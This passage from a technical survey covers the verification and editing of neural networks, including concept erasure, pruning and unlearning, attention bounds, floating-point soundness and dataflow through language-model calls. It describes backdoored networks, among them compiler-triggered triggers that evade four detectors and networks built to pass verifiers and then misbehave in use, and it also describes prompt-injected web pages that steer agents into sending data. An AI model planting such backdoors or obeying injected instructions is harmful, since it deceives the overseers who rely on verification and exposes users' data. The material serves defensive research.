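0         (0, -1), (0, 1)      (1, -1), (1, 1)
1         (2, 0)               (1, 0)
```

Before erasure, the first number reveals the label. Afterwards it is always 1, and the second number averages 0 for both labels.

People often summarise the guarantee by saying that no linear classifier can recover the concept. More exactly, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. The proof is short. For a convex loss L and a linear predictor w · x + b,

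average of L(w · x + b, z) over inputs with label z ≥ L(w · μ + b, z),

because the average loss is at least the loss at the average point, and that point is now μ for every label. The constant prediction w · μ + b is therefore at least as good.

Accuracy is not a convex loss, which matters in the example because a linear rule that guesses 0 when the second number exceeds 0.5, and 1 otherwise, is right 75% of the time. A nonlinear rule can be right every time, because the absolute value of the second number determines the label. The network's next layer could compute this absolute value with two ReLUs.

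The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that supplied the means and covariances, and only at the layer where the concept is erased. Later layers may recompute the concept from other information, which is why Belrose and colleagues also tried erasing it at every layer in turn. Even then, erasure does not specify what the model should output, so a behaviour that used the concept may continue in another form.

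### Pruning and other edits judged by tests

Pruning removes neurons or weights. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) ran the network on clean images and removed the least active neurons, on the assumption that some of them served only the backdoor. It did not require proof that a neuron is always inactive, since a neuron that detects a trigger would fail that test.

An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the pruned network further on clean data, which disrupts a backdoor in shared neurons. In the best case, pruning and further training together reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.4 percentage points. The tests used known triggers, and the method gives no bound on the effect of untested ones.

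Pruning works best when a behaviour has its own neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that behaviours often share neurons, so deleting a neuron or attention head can damage unrelated behaviours. Childress and colleagues similarly report that pruning can disable a simple architectural backdoor with a single path, but misses backdoor logic spread over several parts of the network.

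Other edits adjust selected components instead of deleting them. *DeepProv* (2025) chooses which nodes to repair using a graph of how information moved through the network on particular inputs. On a handwritten-digit classifier, edits to all three layers raised accuracy under PGD, a standard search for adversarial inputs, from 3.5% to 73.8%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 97.7% to 97.0%. Under another attack, Square, accuracy rose only from 38.4% to 58.3%, so a defender who tested only against PGD would have overestimated the repair.

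Any method that can remove an unwanted behaviour can also remove a safeguard. *REPAIR* (2025) acknowledges this risk for its own edits to language models.

### Training a capability into removable weights

A developer who controls training can prepare for a removal in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, decide which data may update which part of the network. In its simplest form, the update for a training example x is

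θ ← θ − η · m(x) ⊙ g,

where g is the gradient, η is the step size, and m(x) is a list of zeros and ones that switches the update on or off for each weight. For examples of the capability to be confined, m(x) is 1 only for a chosen block of weights. After training, the developer sets that block to zero and trains briefly to repair any damage to the rest. In one experiment, the researchers used this to remove a small language model's ability to predict stories about forests.

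The labels don't have to be complete. Once the block starts to handle the labelled examples, it is also active on similar unlabelled ones, and much of what the network learns from those ends up in the block too. Filtering the training data doesn't have this effect, because every dangerous document the filter misses trains the whole network.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. Training on the examples to be confined updates only the removable weights. For examples known to be harmless, the method switches those weights off while the network runs, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. They tested the method by removing one language from a model trained on two, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it gave a better balance between removing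 the target and preserving everything else than either data filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing.

The final removal is as simple as deleting a planted branch from the graph, because the developer knows which weights to delete. But there is no proof that the capability is confined to those weights, so developers still rely on tests for evidence. The method also doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained, or with a behaviour that nobody labelled.

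### When later layers compensate

Deleting a component may change a network's output less than the component's normal contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, switched off one attention layer at a time in a language model and measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the prediction. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, partly compensating for the missing layer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the score of the most likely token, reduced it less when an earlier layer stopped supporting that token. The same effects appeared in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout does not explain them.

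Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads and traced some of the compensation to the final LayerNorm. Suppose two components write values of 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, and the normalisation divides by the total length, which is 5. The second component then contributes 4/5, or 0.8. Without the first component, the length is 4, and the second contributes 1. This requires no mechanism for detecting the deletion. They found that the change in scale could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Small groups of neurons also compensated, but the overall compensation was incomplete and varied widely between prompts.

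Self-repair makes it harder both to find the components that produce a behaviour and to remove the behaviour by deleting them. A researcher who ranks components by the effect of deleting them may miss an important one because others make up for its loss. The behaviour may also continue through those other components after the deletion, so the researcher has to measure it again in the edited model, preferably on new prompts, and may have to repeat the search.

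### When the behaviour comes back

An edit that removes a behaviour can pass every test and still be easy to reverse. A proof about the edited weights does not prevent reversal either, because it no longer applies once someone trains the model further.

If a model's score rises when it is retrained on removed material, it may be recovering knowledge it still had or learning the material afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate these explanations. They divided the facts that a model was supposed to have lost into two groups that gave no clues about each other, then trained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. If the second group had been removed, this training should not have brought it back. For facts that the models had learned in their original training, it restored 88% of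 the accuracy they had before the removal, so the methods tested had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

Selective gradient masking resists retraining better, but it only slows recovery. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, the model needed seven times as many training steps as a model edited by RMU to regain its original performance on the removed material. RMU is a common method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal values on a chosen topic.

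Another remedy is distillation, which discards the old weights and trains a new network to reproduce the existing network's outputs. If the existing network no longer shows the behaviour, its outputs should teach little of it, and the new network does not inherit any copy hidden in the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that distilled models were much harder to retrain to show the removed behaviour than the edited models they learned from. A variant that needs less computation starts from a copy of the edited model with noise added to its weights. In tests with synthetic languages and arithmetic, this variant was about as robust as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but used 60 to 80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data.

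Developers can also filter the data before training, so that there is less to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, because filtering left intact their general ability to read and apply information, which the developers wanted to keep.

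## Models whose computation is decided at run time

A language model's prompt supplies information the model can use, and in some systems it also determines which operations run. An agent may read a file and choose the next program to run based on the file's contents, so no complete graph of the agent's computation exists before it starts. Functional programming has precise terms for how much of a computation an analyser can know in advance.

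### What a program reveals before it runs

Each of these small programs reads text files.

```
applicative   a = read("one.txt")
              b = read("two.txt")
              return a + b

selective     a = read("one.txt")
              if a > 0:  return read("two.txt")
              else:      return read("three.txt")

monadic       a = read("one.txt")
              return read(a)      // a is the name of another file
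```

In an *applicative* computation, the steps and the connections between them do not depend on any data. McBride and Paterson described the pattern in *Applicative programming with effects* (2008). An applicative program that reads one.txt and two.txt will read both whatever they contain, so an analyser can list the files without opening them. Capriotti and Kaposi's *Free Applicative Functors* (2014) shows how to store such a program as a data structure that other software can inspect. One of their examples is a parser for command-line options, which lets software list every option without parsing anything.

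A *monadic* computation can use an earlier result to choose its next step. For example, if a program opens one.txt and uses the result to choose the next file, an analyser can identify one.txt but not the file that follows.

Mokhov, Lukyanov and colleagues introduced the middle case in *Selective Applicative Functors* (2019). A *selective* computation has branches that are all known in advance, but it chooses between them at run time. An analyser can report that the selective program must read one.txt and may read two.txt or three.txt. This is useful for a build system, which needs a task's possible dependencies before running it.

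The difference is visible in the types. Let F(A) stand for a computation that produces a value of type A, and A → B for a function from A to B. The basic ways to combine two steps are then

```
applicative   F(A → B)    and   F(A)        give   F(B)
selective     F(A or B)   and   F(A → B)    give   F(B)
monadic       F(A)        and   A → F(B)    give   F(B)
```

In the applicative and selective cases, both ingredients are computations that an analyser can inspect. The selective combination runs the second only if the first produces an A. In the monadic case, the second ingredient is a function that returns a computation only after receiving a value, so an analyser cannot inspect the next step without running the previous one.

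### Four systems on this scale

These definitions concern programs with effects such as reading files. Applying them to models is an analogy in which operators take the place of file reads.

| System | Closest pattern | Known in advance | Decided at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image classifier | Applicative | Every operator and connection | Only the values |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Selective | Every expert | Which experts process each token |
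| Language model that feeds its own samples back in | Monadic, but with the same step repeated | The graph for one step | The tokens and the number of steps |
| Agent that writes and runs code | Monadic | The model and the programming language | The programs |

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small network, called the router, that picks a few of them for each token. If the router picks two of eight experts in each of 32 layers, a token can take any of about 10⁴⁶ routes. An analyser can cover them all without listing them by assuming that every expert might run and combining the results, as dataflow analysis combines facts where two paths through a program join. The conclusions are sound but less precise than those for a single route.

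To generate text, a program samples one token from a language model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the reply has a maximum length, an analyser could in principle lay out all the steps as one fixed graph. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even a ten-token reply has about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, and a sound analysis has to cover them all. The arrays also grow with the text, and a tool like the Batch Isolation Checker needs arrays of fixed size.

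The code-writing agent is the extreme case, because the operations in its next step do not exist until it writes them.

### Splitting a network at its decisions

Some networks save time by stopping early on easy inputs.

```
h, confidence = first_half(x)
if confidence > 0.8:
    return quick_answer(h)
return second_half(h)
```

A compiler can turn each of the three functions into its own static graph and leave the `if` to an ordinary program that calls them. PyTorch's compiler similarly ends a graph when it reaches Python code it cannot capture, and starts another after that code. Each graph is applicative, so the usual optimisations and analyses work on it.

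If range analysis finds that `confidence` lies between 0.4 and 0.9 over some region of inputs, both exits are possible, so the range for the final answer has to include the results of both. If `confidence` lies between 0.85 and 0.95, the second half never runs on that region, and the verifier can ignore it.

Verification tools often lack support for such decisions. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition concerns learned database indexes, which predict where a record is stored. In the original design, one network's rough prediction determines which of several other networks to run. Ladner and colleagues report that this "switch" was inconvenient or unsupported, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network instead. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the original design.

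### Experts shared between users

Choosing a branch at run time can also break isolation between users. Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens from a batch each expert can process. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and the router sends it one from Alice and two from Bob. If Bob's tokens come first, Alice's token skips the expert, so her reply depends on what Bob sent.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) showed that an attacker can fill the rest of a victim's batch with inputs chosen to make an expert drop particular tokens. The effect on the model's output reveals information about the victim's prompt.

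Label tracking would catch the problem, because whether Alice's token fits within an expert's allowance depends on Bob's tokens. The result therefore carries both users' labels, and a checker would correctly reject the graph. Giving each user their own allowance at every expert would keep the labels separate.

Even when users are isolated, the choice of experts reveals information about the text. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), someone who knows which experts processed each token can recover much of the text. The paper therefore recommends treating records of these choices as sensitive. Program analysts call this kind of leak an implicit flow. If a program writes "yes" to a log when a secret is positive and "no" otherwise, the log reveals whether the secret is positive, although no instruction copied the secret there. An analyser has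 to label the choice of branch as well as the data that passes through the branch.

### Attention as a borderline case

For a token at position i, an attention layer computes

sⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ)

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ,

where the sums cover position i and all earlier positions. The query qᵢ, the keys kⱼ and the values vⱼ are lists of numbers that the layer computes from the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The second line is softmax, which turns the scores s into positive weights that add up to 1.

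Attention is applicative because its operators and connections are the same for every prompt of a given length. But the attention weights act as a soft choice between tokens. If the weight a₇ is close to 1, the output is almost a copy of v₇, and with a different prompt it might be almost a copy of v₃. The route the data takes therefore depends on values computed at run time.

Labels for the separate words of a prompt mix in attention layers because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. The labels can stay separate only where the architecture forces a weight to zero. Most language models do this to prevent tokens from attending to later ones. Some also limit certain layers to a window of recent tokens, but information can still travel beyond the window over several layers.

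*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about attention weights using the proof assistant Lean. First, in a standard transformer, a very small change to one token can affect another position only through attention, and each step of its effect is at most the attention weight times a constant. Second, a small weight does not prove that the effect is negligible. A token with a weight of 0.001 still adds 1 to the output if its value is 1,000, and later layers can amplify a smaller contribution.

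### Bounds on softmax

Numerical bounds have a similar difficulty with attention. Suppose an attention head reads three tokens with values 0, 1 and 4, and the only bound on each token's score s is that exp(s) lies between 1 and 2. Each weight can then be anywhere from 1/5 to 1/2. A verifier that treats the weights as independent ignores that they add up to 1, and gets an upper bound of 1 · 1/2 + 4 · 1/2 = 2.5. If all three values were 4, the output would always be 4, but independent weights would allow anything from 2.4 to 6.

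Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute the exact maximum for given score ranges. If only one score changes, the output moves in a single direction, towards that token's value or away from it. The maximum must therefore occur with every score at one end of its range. For K tokens this leaves 2^K combinations, but only K + 1 of them matter, because the scores to raise always belong to the tokens with the largest values. For the three tokens, the candidates are

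```
tokens with exp(s) = 2        output
none                          (0 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 1.67
the one with value 4          (0 + 1 + 8) / 4 = 2.25
those with values 4 and 1     (0 + 2 + 8) / 5 = 2
all three                     (0 + 2 + 8) / 6 = 1.67
```

so the exact maximum is 2.25.

They added this calculation to CROWN, the linear-bound method, and tested it on small attention models that classify handwritten digits. The models split each image into patches, which serve as tokens. The table shows the share of correctly classified images for which each method proved that the answer could not change.

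| Task | Tokens | Change allowed per pixel | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large for two digits, but with all ten digits the method still fails on most images. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the separate score ranges alone, so any further improvement has to use information that those ranges leave out.

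### The product of queries and keys

The score ranges come from bounding products of queries and keys. If q and k are single numbers between 0 and 1, then qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k, and which bound is tighter depends on the input. An influential earlier verifier for transformers made the same choice for every input.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The smaller of q and k equals

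q − ReLU(q − k).

With the usual lower bound αz for ReLU(z), where α lies between 0 and 1, this gives

qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk,

which is linear and true for every such α. The verifier can then adjust α separately for each product, as α,β-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ten sentiment classifiers. The standard models had one to six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact language model, had four. For each sentence, they looked for the largest change to one word's embedding that the verifier could prove harmless. This change was close to the earlier verifier's for one-layer models, up to 3.6 times as large for six-layer models, and up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT. Deeper models benefit more because the improvement accumulates across layers.

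Other researchers are working on the same operations. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes two adjustable linear domains for these products. *ZonoGPT*, by Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026), works towards an abstract domain for large GPT models.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi blame softmax attention for the difficulty of verifying transformers. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) traces the difficulty more precisely to the product of a varying query with the keys. The worst case for one head can be computed efficiently to any accuracy if the query is fixed, or if each word can change only to one of a listed set of substitutes, despite the enormous number of combined substitutions. But when a query and a key can both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Once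 the scores can move by a moderate amount, no efficient method can guarantee an error below 0.5% of the output's range on every such head, unless P = NP.

Tight score ranges are also insufficient because a token's score and value depend on the same embedding. Suppose a head reads two tokens. One has exp(s) = 1 and value 0. The other depends on a number t between −1 and 1, with exp(s) = 2ᵗ and value 1 − t/2. Its weight can be as high as 2/3 and its value as high as 1.5, which gives an upper bound of 1. But the weight is highest when t is 1 and the value is highest when t is −1. The output is actually

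2ᵗ(1 − t/2) / (2ᵗ + 1),

which never exceeds about 0.52.

Ataei's method tracks products of weights and token changes, so it can represent this connection. Ataei compared it with CROWN separately on each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 model. The table shows the typical gap between each bound and the worst case, as a percentage of the distance the head's output could actually move. The size of the change is relative to the length of each token's vector.

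| Query | Size of change | CROWN | Ataei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

For the varying queries, the worst case is the worst that a search found, because no exact calculation was available. Ataei's bound was tighter than CROWN's in every case, typically by a factor of 4 to 22, but each bound took a median of 10 to 22 seconds to compute, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN.

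### From one head to a whole language model

A language model combines many heads and layers, so overestimates build up. Ataei gives an example from LayerNorm, which calculates a variance from 768 numbers in this model. If a perturbation to these numbers has Euclidean length at most ρ, the squared changes sum to at most ρ². But a verifier that bounds each square separately must allow up to ρ² for each, for a total of 768ρ². LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which reduces the overestimate from a factor of 768 to 767.

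Ataei also estimated this effect for calculations through a complete GPT-2 block. Bounding one operation at a time overestimates the maximum of the nonlinear part of the result by a median factor of about 140, and CROWN's actual bounds were somewhat looser still. Adjusting slopes more carefully cannot remove this error, because it comes from treating the operations separately.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for all of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. For 40% of a sample of 50 texts, its method certified that the most likely next token would stay the same if the embeddings changed by up to 0.002. However, the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen through tests. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the texts, but tests showed that some of the certificates were unsound. With a factor of 2, 450 tests found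 no unsound certificates. This is useful evidence of stability, but a proof would require deriving the factor instead of choosing it through tests.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem of depth by verifying one layer at a time. They check whether networks used to explain a model's internal values, such as transcoders, still match the model when the prompt is rephrased. For each layer, they collect the internal values that paraphrases produce and verify the explanation over the smallest convex region containing them. The guarantee covers that region, but they do not prove that every permitted change to the prompt leads there, which would require bounds through all the earlier layers.

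The best training method tested reduced the provable error for one layer of GPT-2 by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed the same under paraphrasing. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym.

The network to be verified in the safeNLP benchmark is a small sentence classifier, not a language model. The classifier has one layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. Its inputs are embeddings of 30 numbers from Sentence-BERT, a transformer that the proof does not cover. One version is for questions about whether a chatbot is human, and another is for medical queries. The benchmark's designers suggest using such a classifier as a filter in front of a larger system, which would remain unverified.

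The competition also includes two small vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three. Their designers replaced LayerNorm with a simpler operation and limited each layer to three attention heads. The networks classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Current whole-model proofs for transformers therefore mostly cover networks made small or simplified for verification.

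### Dataflow through a language-model call

Many ordinary programs now call a language model as one step. The program below summarises a web page for a user and emails the result.

```
prompt  = "Summarise this page for " + name + ": " + page
summary = model(prompt)
send(address, summary)
```

Dataflow analysis can follow `name` and `page` into the prompt, and `summary` into the email. It can't follow data through the model call in between, because the model has no readable code. The analyser needs a dataflow summary of the call that states which inputs the output depended on.

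The analyser could simply assume that a call's output depends on every input. This misses no dependencies, but it spreads labels too widely. After a few calls, almost all the program's data may carry the label "untrusted", and a rule against emailing untrusted data would block nearly every email. The analyser could instead assume that the output inherits no labels from the inputs, but then it would miss cases where instructions hidden in `page` determine what the program sends.

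Xu and colleagues studied calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects and found that 12 to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Their tool, Sightline, is meant to identify these inputs from the model's attention to each one.

The amount of attention an input receives does not by itself show how much it affects the output. A head can attend strongly to an input and then discard the information, and an input that receives little attention can decide the answer. Common measures of how sensitive the output is to each input shrink in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives its chosen token. When the model is almost certain, the measured sensitivity is therefore close to zero, even for an input that is the only reason the model answers "yes". Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens in one in five outputs. Deleting an input to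 see what changes also fails when the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt.

Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then uses further examples to set a threshold that should miss at most a chosen share of real flows. With a target of 1%, it missed about 1% of real flows and removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of false ones, depending on the model. The best alternative removed less than two thirds as many. Sightline needs one extra pass through the model, which takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. Asking another language model to judge the flow takes about 13 seconds per input.

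The 1% is a statistical guarantee, not a sound bound. It holds on average, and only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker writing a malicious web page has an incentive to use text that does not resemble them. In a test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through a rule that blocked actions based on untrusted data. That is encouraging, but a security analyst would still need to test attacks designed to hide their influence from Sightline.

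Sightline also needs the actual prompt and reply, so it summarises calls that have already happened. A purely static analysis of the program still has to assume that every input reaches the output.

### When the model chooses the next step

In the email program, a person wrote the steps that follow the call, but in an agent, the model's reply determines them. An agent that can only choose from a fixed list of tools is close to the selective case. The analyser can list and check every tool that may run, although the number and order of the calls remain unknown.

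When an agent writes its own code, the analyser has to check each program after it is written and before it runs. This can block a harmful program, but earlier programs may already have sent data or changed files. Rice's theorem also applies to these programs if the agent writes in a general-purpose language.

A developer can recover some of the lost structure by requiring the agent to produce a complete plan before it reads any untrusted data. The plan might be to read a web page, summarise it and save the summary in a particular file. The page can then affect what the summary contains, but it cannot add a step that emails the user's passwords. For that one task, the agent's actions form an applicative computation, and an analyser can check the whole plan before any step runs. However, the agent can no longer change its plan in response to what it reads.

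## Exact mathematics and rounded arithmetic

Even when every operation is specified in advance, an analyser may be unable to determine a network's exact output, because computers round the result of most operations. Analysers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, where the order of addition does not affect the sum. In floating-point arithmetic, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding and therefore the result.

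A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits: 53 in double precision (64 bits), 24 in single precision (32 bits) and only 8 in the 16-bit format bf16. Just above 2^53, double precision has room only for even numbers, so the computer has to round 2^53 + 1. If it rounds towards −∞, then

```
(2^53 + 1) - 2^53  =  2^53 - 2^53  =  0
(2^53 - 2^53) + 1  =  0 + 1        =  1
```

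The usual mode, rounding to the nearest number with ties going to the even digit, gives the same two answers. The result depends on precision as well as order. For example, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0 in single precision, which rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24, but 1 in double precision, which can store 2^24 + 1 exactly.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

These examples come from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), which distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, given the precision and the orders of operations its hardware and software may use.

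Careful interval analysis already allows for rounding in the analyser's own calculations, by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Applied to the sum above, it gives

```
(2^53 + 1) - 2^53:   [2^53, 2^53 + 2] - 2^53  =  [0, 2]
(2^53 - 2^53) + 1:   [0, 0] + 1               =  [1, 1]
```

Both intervals contain the exact answer, 1, so both are theoretically sound. But the second excludes 0, the result a computer would get by adding in the first order.

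Szász and colleagues proved that, in any standard floating-point format and rounding mode, some sums have a possible result outside the interval computed by interval analysis if the deployed network may add in any order. The interval always contains the exact result. Interval analysis is practically sound if the deployed order is fixed and the analyser follows it with the same precision and rounding. Otherwise, the analyser would have to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find them, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard. Tighter abstract domains such as DeepPoly and CROWN do not help, because they do the same calculation as interval analysis on a plain sum of constants.

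### Networks that passed verification and failed in use

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the computer running it. Some versions responded to numerical precision, and three responded to the order of additions. Each version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in normal operation and 0.11% when the hidden behaviour was active. Changing the batch size from 1 to 10 on the same GPU software switched one network between normal and hidden behaviour.

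They then ran eight verifiers on 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of them.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

Every verifier failed on precision and on the third addition-order network. The precision failures are more serious because switching between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic is an ordinary change. None of the tested computers activated the third addition-order network, although a permitted order of additions would. Szász and colleagues attribute the passes on the second addition-order network to luck, for example because some verifiers used wider intervals.

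These networks were designed to mislead. In an earlier paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied networks trained in the normal way. They looked for images that MIPVerify certified as robust even though the running network misclassified another image in the certified region. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of convolution and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

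Jia and Rinard first adjusted each image's brightness until MIPVerify could only just certify it, so the failure rate does not apply to ordinary images. CROWN's looser bounds happened to leave a safety margin, and it certified none of the adjusted digit images.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether such a margin is enough. The certifier has a formal proof of correctness and calculates exactly, but it assumes that the network does too. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the usual region sizes.

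Murray then changed the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger, while leaving the exact function almost the same. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. Rounding is therefore a small risk in a normally trained network from a trusted source, but a much larger one when someone untrusted supplied the weights.

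### Compilers that change answers

Proofs of rewrite rules often treat tensor elements as real numbers too. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example of a rewrite that is exact in real arithmetic:

```
original   ((0.1 * x + 0.3) - 0.1) / sqrt(1.0)
compiled   0.1 * x + 0.2
```

Suppose x is 1 and both the compiler and the network use double precision. The original gives 0.30000000000000004. The compiler calculates its new constant as 0.3 − 0.1, which rounds to slightly less than 0.2, and the compiled version gives 0.3. If the network chose class A whenever this value exceeded 0.3, compiling it would change the answer.

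Chen and colleagues compared three image classifiers with their compiled versions, using three compilers on a CPU and a GPU. The original and compiled versions' scores always differed, by 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, but their predicted classes matched for all 100 sampled images in every setting.

Such samples can miss deliberate differences. Chen and colleagues also built models with a trigger that had no effect until an official, unmodified compiler processed them. After compilation, the trigger always worked. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the uncompiled models. Comparing the graphs before and after compilation would not help here, because the compiler made only changes its rules permit.

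They also found patterns that changed the compiled model's answer in 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had tampered with. They started from inputs whose two highest scores were nearly equal, so the result shows that such inputs exist but doesn't show how often users encounter them.

Precision changes have also caused faults in a commercial service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how its Claude models calculated next-token probabilities in bf16, while the XLA compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Operations then gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. In August 2025 engineers removed a workaround for this, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a separate compiler fault. InfoQ (2025) reports that the second fault affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

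### Answers that depend on the batch

A language model's answer can change because the server is busier, even if the model has not been recompiled. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. The runs produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

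Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model server can give different results for the same input because the batch size varies with how many other people are using the server. In a large batch, each GPU core can add up whole rows by itself. In a small one, the software may split a row's sum between several cores to keep them busy, which groups the additions differently. The variation is commonly attributed to GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order, but the kernels that run a language model give identical results each time they process the same batch.

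A rounding difference changes the chosen token only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but a single changed token becomes part of the context for everything after it. This is more likely to happen in a long answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs. The standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

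Average accuracy can stay nearly constant while individual outputs change. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, but the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that a model that refuses a harmful request in a test will nearly always refuse it when a busy server batches it with other requests. Automatic scoring of three small models suggested that batching changed 0.51% of safety results, but a manual check of 63 suspected changes confirmed only 17, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. In a separate test on 55 prompts that had seemed sensitive to batching, 22 results changed with standard software and none changed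 with software that fixes the order of additions. Because a busy service handles many requests, even at this low rate, Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the same batch settings and software as the deployed model.

### When is a counterexample valid?

The annual verification competition has to decide whether a tool's counterexample breaks a property, and rounding can make the answer unclear. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the problem. For example, the output of the earlier network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. With a small tolerance on the inputs, a tool could submit x₁ = 1.00001 and x₂ = 0, which gives 2.00002. The organisers could then have had to accept both a correct proof and a counterexample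 to it.

In 2026 the competition organizers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the property's input conditions exactly. They then ran the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and checked the output. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, they judged the counterexample correct and penalized any tool that had claimed a proof. If the output only came within 10⁻⁴ of violating the property, they still gave full points to the tool that submitted the counterexample, but they did not penalize the other tools.

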